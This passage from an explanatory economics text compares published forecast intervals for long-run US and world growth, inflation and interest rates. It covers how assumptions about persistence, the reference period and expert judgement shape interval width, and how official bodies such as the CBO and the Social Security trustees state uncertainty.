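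Short-term interest rates appear in both kinds of test, so the results can be roughly compared. Lunsford and West applied the same Bayesian method to annual rates, with a 25-year horizon and rolling samples of 48 years, so the horizon is again about half the sample. Their nominal 68% intervals had a median coverage of 25%, while Müller and Watson's nominal 67% intervals for daily Treasury bill rates covered 53%. For equity returns, the corresponding figures are 55% for Lunsford and West and 71% for Müller and Watson.

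Lunsford and West used eight waves in the rolling samples instead of 12, and nine countries instead of one. Their test also has only about four separate windows per country. If hits in the nine countries had a correlation of 0.3, the gap between 25% and 53% would be about two standard errors. The correlation is probably higher because interest rates rose and fell together across countries, so chance may explain more of the gap. But if the gap is real, the method does much worse over decades of interest rates than the daily test implies.

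## How wide are intervals for economic growth over the next 50 to 100 years?

Published 90% intervals for growth in US income per head over the next 50 years run from 0.8% to 2.8% a year in one study and from −2.9% to 6.5% in another. Backtests can't show which is better, because the record contains only two separate 50-year periods. Governments still need long-run growth projections for pensions and climate policy. Estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide requires projections for up to several centuries, because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long.

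The narrow interval comes from Müller and Watson and the wide one from Chudý and colleagues. Two other studies cover the whole world. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) contains the final version of the joint model of 113 countries. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimates growth up to 2100 using an expert survey and an econometric method. The table gives intervals for average growth in GDP per person, in per cent a year.

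| Source and method | Data | Level | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Watson, Bayesian | US, 1947–2014 | 67% | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Same | US, 1947–2014 | 90% | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.7 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Same, enlarged | US, 1947–2014 | 90% | 0.3 to 3.7 | −0.3 to 3.0 | −0.6 to 2.9 | −0.9 to 3.2 |
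| Same, Bayesian | US, 1901–2014 | 90% | −1.4 to 6.2 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Chudý and colleagues, block resampling | US, 1947–2014 | 90% | −3.0 to 6.8 | −3.0 to 6.6 | −2.9 to 6.5 | – |
| Same | US, longer annual record | 90% | −5.0 to 8.4 | −4.3 to 8.5 | −4.9 to 8.2 | −4.5 to 8.0 |
| Müller and colleagues, joint model, US | 113 countries, 1900–2017 | 67% | – | – | 0.6 to 2.7 | 0.7 to 2.6 (100 years) |
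| Same, world | 113 countries, 1900–2017 | 67% | – | – | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 (100 years) |
| Christensen and colleagues, world | Expert survey and econometric method | about 68% | – | – | – | 1.0 to 3.2 (2010–2100) |

The rows for the joint model use figures from its 2019 working paper. Christensen and colleagues give a median of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The last row spans one standard deviation either side of the median, which is a 68% interval if the distribution is normal.

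### From growth rates to incomes

Growth of g a year for h years multiplies income by (1 + g)ʰ, so a narrow interval for annual growth can imply a wide one for income. Müller and Watson's 80% Bayesian interval for average US growth over the 75 years from 2014 is 1.3% to 2.5% a year. At those rates, income would grow by a factor of 1.013⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 to 1.025⁷⁵ ≈ 6.4, so Americans in 2089 would be between about 2.6 and 6.4 times as rich as in 2014.

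As the horizon lengthens, the interval for growth can therefore narrow while the interval for income widens. In the second row of the table, growth of 0.3% to 3.7% a year for ten years would raise income by between 3% and 44%, so the upper income is 1.4 times the lower one. The 75-year growth interval is only about half as wide, but income would end at between 2.0 and 7.4 times its starting level, so the upper income is 3.8 times the lower one. With the enlarged interval, income could halve or grow more than tenfold.

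### Why one set of intervals is so much wider

At a 25-year horizon, Müller and Watson's 90% Bayesian interval is 2.3 percentage points wide, while that of Chudý and colleagues is 9.6 points wide. Both use post-war quarterly data for the same variable, and they differ mainly in the persistence they assume. Müller and Watson average over many values of the persistence parameter d, while Chudý and colleagues set it at 0.5, where intervals no longer narrow with the horizon. Between ten and fifty years, the Bayesian interval narrows from 3.4 points to 2.0, while that of Chudý and colleagues goes only from 9.8 to 9.3.

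By a rough calculation, d can explain nearly all of the width. When d is 0.5, future shocks give the error in a long average a standard deviation about 0.8 times that of a single quarter's shock, however long the horizon. Quarterly growth at an annual rate has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so the 90% interval should be about ±5, close to the published ±4.8. If growth were independent from quarter to quarter, the factor for a 25-year average would be about 0.12 instead of 0.8, even after allowing for error in the estimated mean.

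Chudý and colleagues point out that wide intervals, which people often treat as a failure of the method, may reflect real uncertainty. That is fair in general, but the narrower intervals for income per head are more believable than their 50-year interval of −2.9% to 6.5% a year, which means that income could fall by three-quarters or grow 23-fold. US growth averaged 1.4% a year in 1901–1930, 2.2% in 1931–1960, 2.5% in 1961–1990 and 1.5% in 1991–2017, even though these periods include the Depression and two world wars. Their method also gives a 25-year interval for consumption per head (−0.4% to 4.4%) that is only half as wide as the one for income per head, although the two are unlikely to grow at very different rates for decades.

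Müller and Watson's intervals also have a consistency problem. Their 90% Bayesian interval for average annual growth in labour productivity over 75 years is 0.0% to 3.2%, much wider than the 0.9% to 2.7% for income per head. Income per head is output per hour times hours worked per person, so both intervals can be right only if hours per person rise whenever productivity grows slowly and fall whenever it grows fast. The method treats each series separately and doesn't ensure that the results agree, so the interval for income may be somewhat too narrow.

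The joint model also gives a wide interval for US growth over 50 years. Its 67% interval is 2.1 points wide, more than twice the width of Müller and Watson's Bayesian interval at the same level (0.9 points). This is closer to the width of their enlarged interval, which runs from 0.7% to 2.4% (1.7 points). Both the joint model and the enlarged interval give more weight to the possibility that the average growth rate drifts and that the slow growth after 2000 will last.

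The ten-year forecasts from 2014 can now be checked. US income per head grew by about 1.8% a year from 2014 to 2024, inside every interval in the ten-year column. This was close to the middle of the intervals, which slightly favours the narrower ones, but it is a single observation.

### Countries that catch up and countries that don't

An interval for one country's growth over a century depends on whether poor countries catch up with rich ones. Müller and colleagues estimate the speed of catch-up from the data. In their joint model, the common path follows the average of the rich countries in the OECD, and each country's gap from that path fades at its own speed. They measure this speed by the half-life, the time after which the correlation between a country's present and future gap has fallen to one half.

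Pooled over all countries, the 90% interval for the half-life of a gap runs from 78 to 502 years. The median is 338 years for OECD members and 211 for other countries. With a half-life of 211 years, about 72% of a gap is left after a century. A gap can fade so slowly that a century of data shows no convergence, even though the model assumes that every gap fades eventually. The historical record is consistent with this. Müller and colleagues use the shares of countries that moved between income quartiles from one 29-year period to the next. They calculate that a country in the poorest quarter has more than a 75% chance of still being in the poorer half after 280 years.

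Three countries illustrate the range:

- The United States has a median half-life of 413 years, so its forecast stays close to the common path.
- Singapore was the second-richest country at the end of the sample. Its expected growth over the next century is only 1.4% a year, because the model pulls it back towards the mean.
- Liberia is very poor and has a half-life of about 70 years, so the model implies fast growth. But its income has also been the most volatile of all. The 90% interval for 50 years ahead includes incomes below those of the 1960s.

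Poor countries have higher forecast growth on average, but their intervals are about as wide. The 67% interval for growth over the next 100 years is 0.8% to 2.6% for OECD members together and 1.1% to 3.0% for all other countries together. For single countries, the average interval is 2.7 percentage points wide over 50 years and 2.2 points wide over 100, because averaging over more years reduces uncertainty by more than drift in trend growth adds to it.

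Having data on many countries also makes a partial backtest possible. Müller and colleagues re-estimated the model on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecast the following 20 to 40 years. From 1977, the forecasts of countries' positions relative to the common path were too optimistic. At 20 years, 57% of outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of their forecast distributions, and at 40 years, 46% did. The corresponding forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably well calibrated. Growth along the common path fell between the 20th and 41st percentiles of its forecast distribution in all six tests. The six periods overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence of optimism. The 100-year intervals cannot be tested this way.

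### What experts add to a model

Before these studies, forecasters usually described long-run uncertainty with a range of point forecasts. In an earlier conference paper, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus criticised this practice because it only partly bounds the uncertainty. If five economists all expected growth of 2%, the range would have zero width, however unsure each was. Christensen et al. therefore used a sample of expert forecasts to estimate the uncertainty in growth itself, for the world and for regions.

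The 2018 results imply far more uncertainty than earlier forecasts did. World income per head would grow by a factor of 2.4 between 2010 and 2100 if growth were one standard deviation below the median, and by a factor of 17 if it were one standard deviation above. High growth usually means more emissions, so extreme climate change is more likely than people had assumed. There are also important consequences for social insurance in the United States, according to the study.

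Experts can use knowledge that a series of past growth rates doesn't contain, such as how many children were born last year or how much room China still has to copy foreign technology. But nobody can check their judgement at this horizon. Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters understated their uncertainty even a year ahead, and nobody has ninety-year forecasts from the 1930s to compare with what happened. A model estimates persistence from a long record and can apply the same rule to every country, but it has no information about anything without a precedent in that record.

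The joint model's 67% interval for world growth over 100 years is 1.1% to 3.0% a year, close to the roughly 1.0% to 3.2% from the expert survey by Christensen and colleagues. This agreement is limited reassurance because the experts based their views on the same century of growth as the model. If that century is a poor guide to future growth, both intervals could be wrong in the same direction.

### How official bodies state the uncertainty

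The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) simulates the future many times, with inputs such as productivity growth drawn from I(0) models. In 2005 it published an 80% interval for growth in income per head over the 75 years from 2004. Müller and Watson found that this interval roughly coincides with their own of 1.3% to 2.5%, although the CBO's method has two faults that they wanted to avoid:

- The CBO kept the model's parameters fixed in every simulation. With 57 years of post-war data and a 75-year horizon, the error in the estimated mean is more than half of the forecast variance under an I(0) model, so leaving it out makes the interval about a third too narrow.
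- The I(0) model ignores mean reversion in the level of GDP. With a negative d, which the data make plausible, long averages vary less than an I(0) model implies, so the interval is too wide.

For income per head, the faults seem to have cancelled, but that was luck and need not happen for other variables. Müller and Watson found that productivity growth may be slightly more persistent than an I(0) series. If so, an I(0) model with fixed parameters understates the uncertainty twice, because it ignores both the extra persistence and the uncertainty about its parameters. Their 90% interval for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, is −0.1% to 2.4% at 75 years, as wide as at 25. The enlarged interval runs from −1.9% to 3.5%.

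The trustees of Social Security mostly avoid probabilities and instead publish an intermediate projection between a low-cost and a high-cost scenario. In a 2021 version of their study, Lunsford and West compared these scenarios with 68% intervals estimated from US data for 1973–2020. The table shows averages for 2021–2045, in per cent a year.

| Variable | Trustees, intermediate | Trustees, low- to high-cost range | Bayesian 68% interval | AR(1) 68% interval |
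|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Productivity growth | 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Inflation | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.0 | −0.4 to 5.1 | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1 | 3.3 to 5.1 | 0.0 to 5.8 | −1.9 to 2.9 |

The trustees' ranges for growth and productivity are similar to the models' intervals, but their ranges for inflation and interest rates are much narrower. If the Bayesian distributions are close to normal, the probability of falling within the trustees' range is a little over 40% for growth in GDP per person and less than 20% for inflation. Someone who reads "low-cost" and "high-cost" as equally cautious for every variable would greatly underestimate the uncertainty about inflation.

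An economist from Social Security objected that one shouldn't judge the scenarios by the models' intervals. Lunsford and West agree that the scenarios may do exactly what the trustees want, and say only that outcomes are more likely to fall outside some ranges than others.

Events since 2021 have supported the models on inflation and the trustees on interest rates. Consumer prices rose by about 4.5% a year between 2020 and 2025. For the 25-year average to end within the trustees' 2021 range, inflation would have to average 2.6% or less over the remaining 20 years, and 1.9% to match the intermediate projection. Lunsford and West thought the trustees' interest-rate projection of 4.1% was on the high side. Their preferred model for interest rates, a random walk, forecast 1.0%, with an interval of −1.7% to 3.7%. The yield on ten-year US government bonds averaged more than 4% in both 2024 and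 2025. The Bayesian interval included rates at that level.

Climate policy has moved from scenarios towards probabilities. The US government's original estimate of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, used five scenarios for growth, population and emissions up to 2100. Critics objected that these didn't cover the true uncertainty. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies suggested using Müller and Watson's approach to forecast growth. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses probabilistic projections of population, growth and emissions that run for about 300 years and include how the three depend on each other.

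### Is the past century a fair sample?

All the statistical intervals in this section assume that future growth will vary roughly as it did in the data, which may not hold because growth patterns have changed before. US growth became so much less volatile after 1946 that an interval built from the earlier data now looks far too wide. Growth in countries outside the OECD rose from 1.4% a year in 1901–1930 to 3.0% in 1991–2017, while growth in the OECD fell from 2.9% in 1961–1990 to 1.4% after 1990. Income per head had grown very slowly for centuries before 1800, so an interval built that year from the previous century of British data would probably have missed the growth of the next century.

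The usual reply is that every interval needs some reference history, so a forecaster who rejects the past century must replace it with something else. Müller and colleagues claim only that the past century's growth is "a useful starting point" for the next. Leaving out an unusual period also implies a forecast that it won't recur. The Social Security economist told Lunsford and West that the trustees thought the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s was unlikely to return. Lunsford and West's paper appeared in November 2021, and by June 2022 US inflation had reached 9.1%, its highest since 1981.

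The choice of reference period matters less at longer horizons. Starting in 1901 instead of 1947 almost doubles the width of Müller and Watson's 90% interval at 25 years, from 2.3 to 4.4 points. At 75 years, the earlier start adds only 0.8 points, because the pre-war volatility averages out over a longer span. The assumption about persistence changes the result far more, as the intervals of Chudý and colleagues show.

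The data hardly constrain how much trend growth drifts, so the joint model's intervals depend on its prior for that drift. A forecaster who expects larger changes of regime than those of the twentieth century can choose a prior that favours more drift. With the standard prior, the 67% interval for growth along the common path over the next 100 years is 0.9% to 2.7%. Halving the drift that the prior favours narrows the interval to 1.3% to 2.6%, and raising the drift by half widens it to 0.5% to 2.9%. Even then, the model allows only for gradual drift around a stable mean and gives little weight to a lasting break on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can estimate from data how likely another such break is in the next hundred years, because history contains only one.
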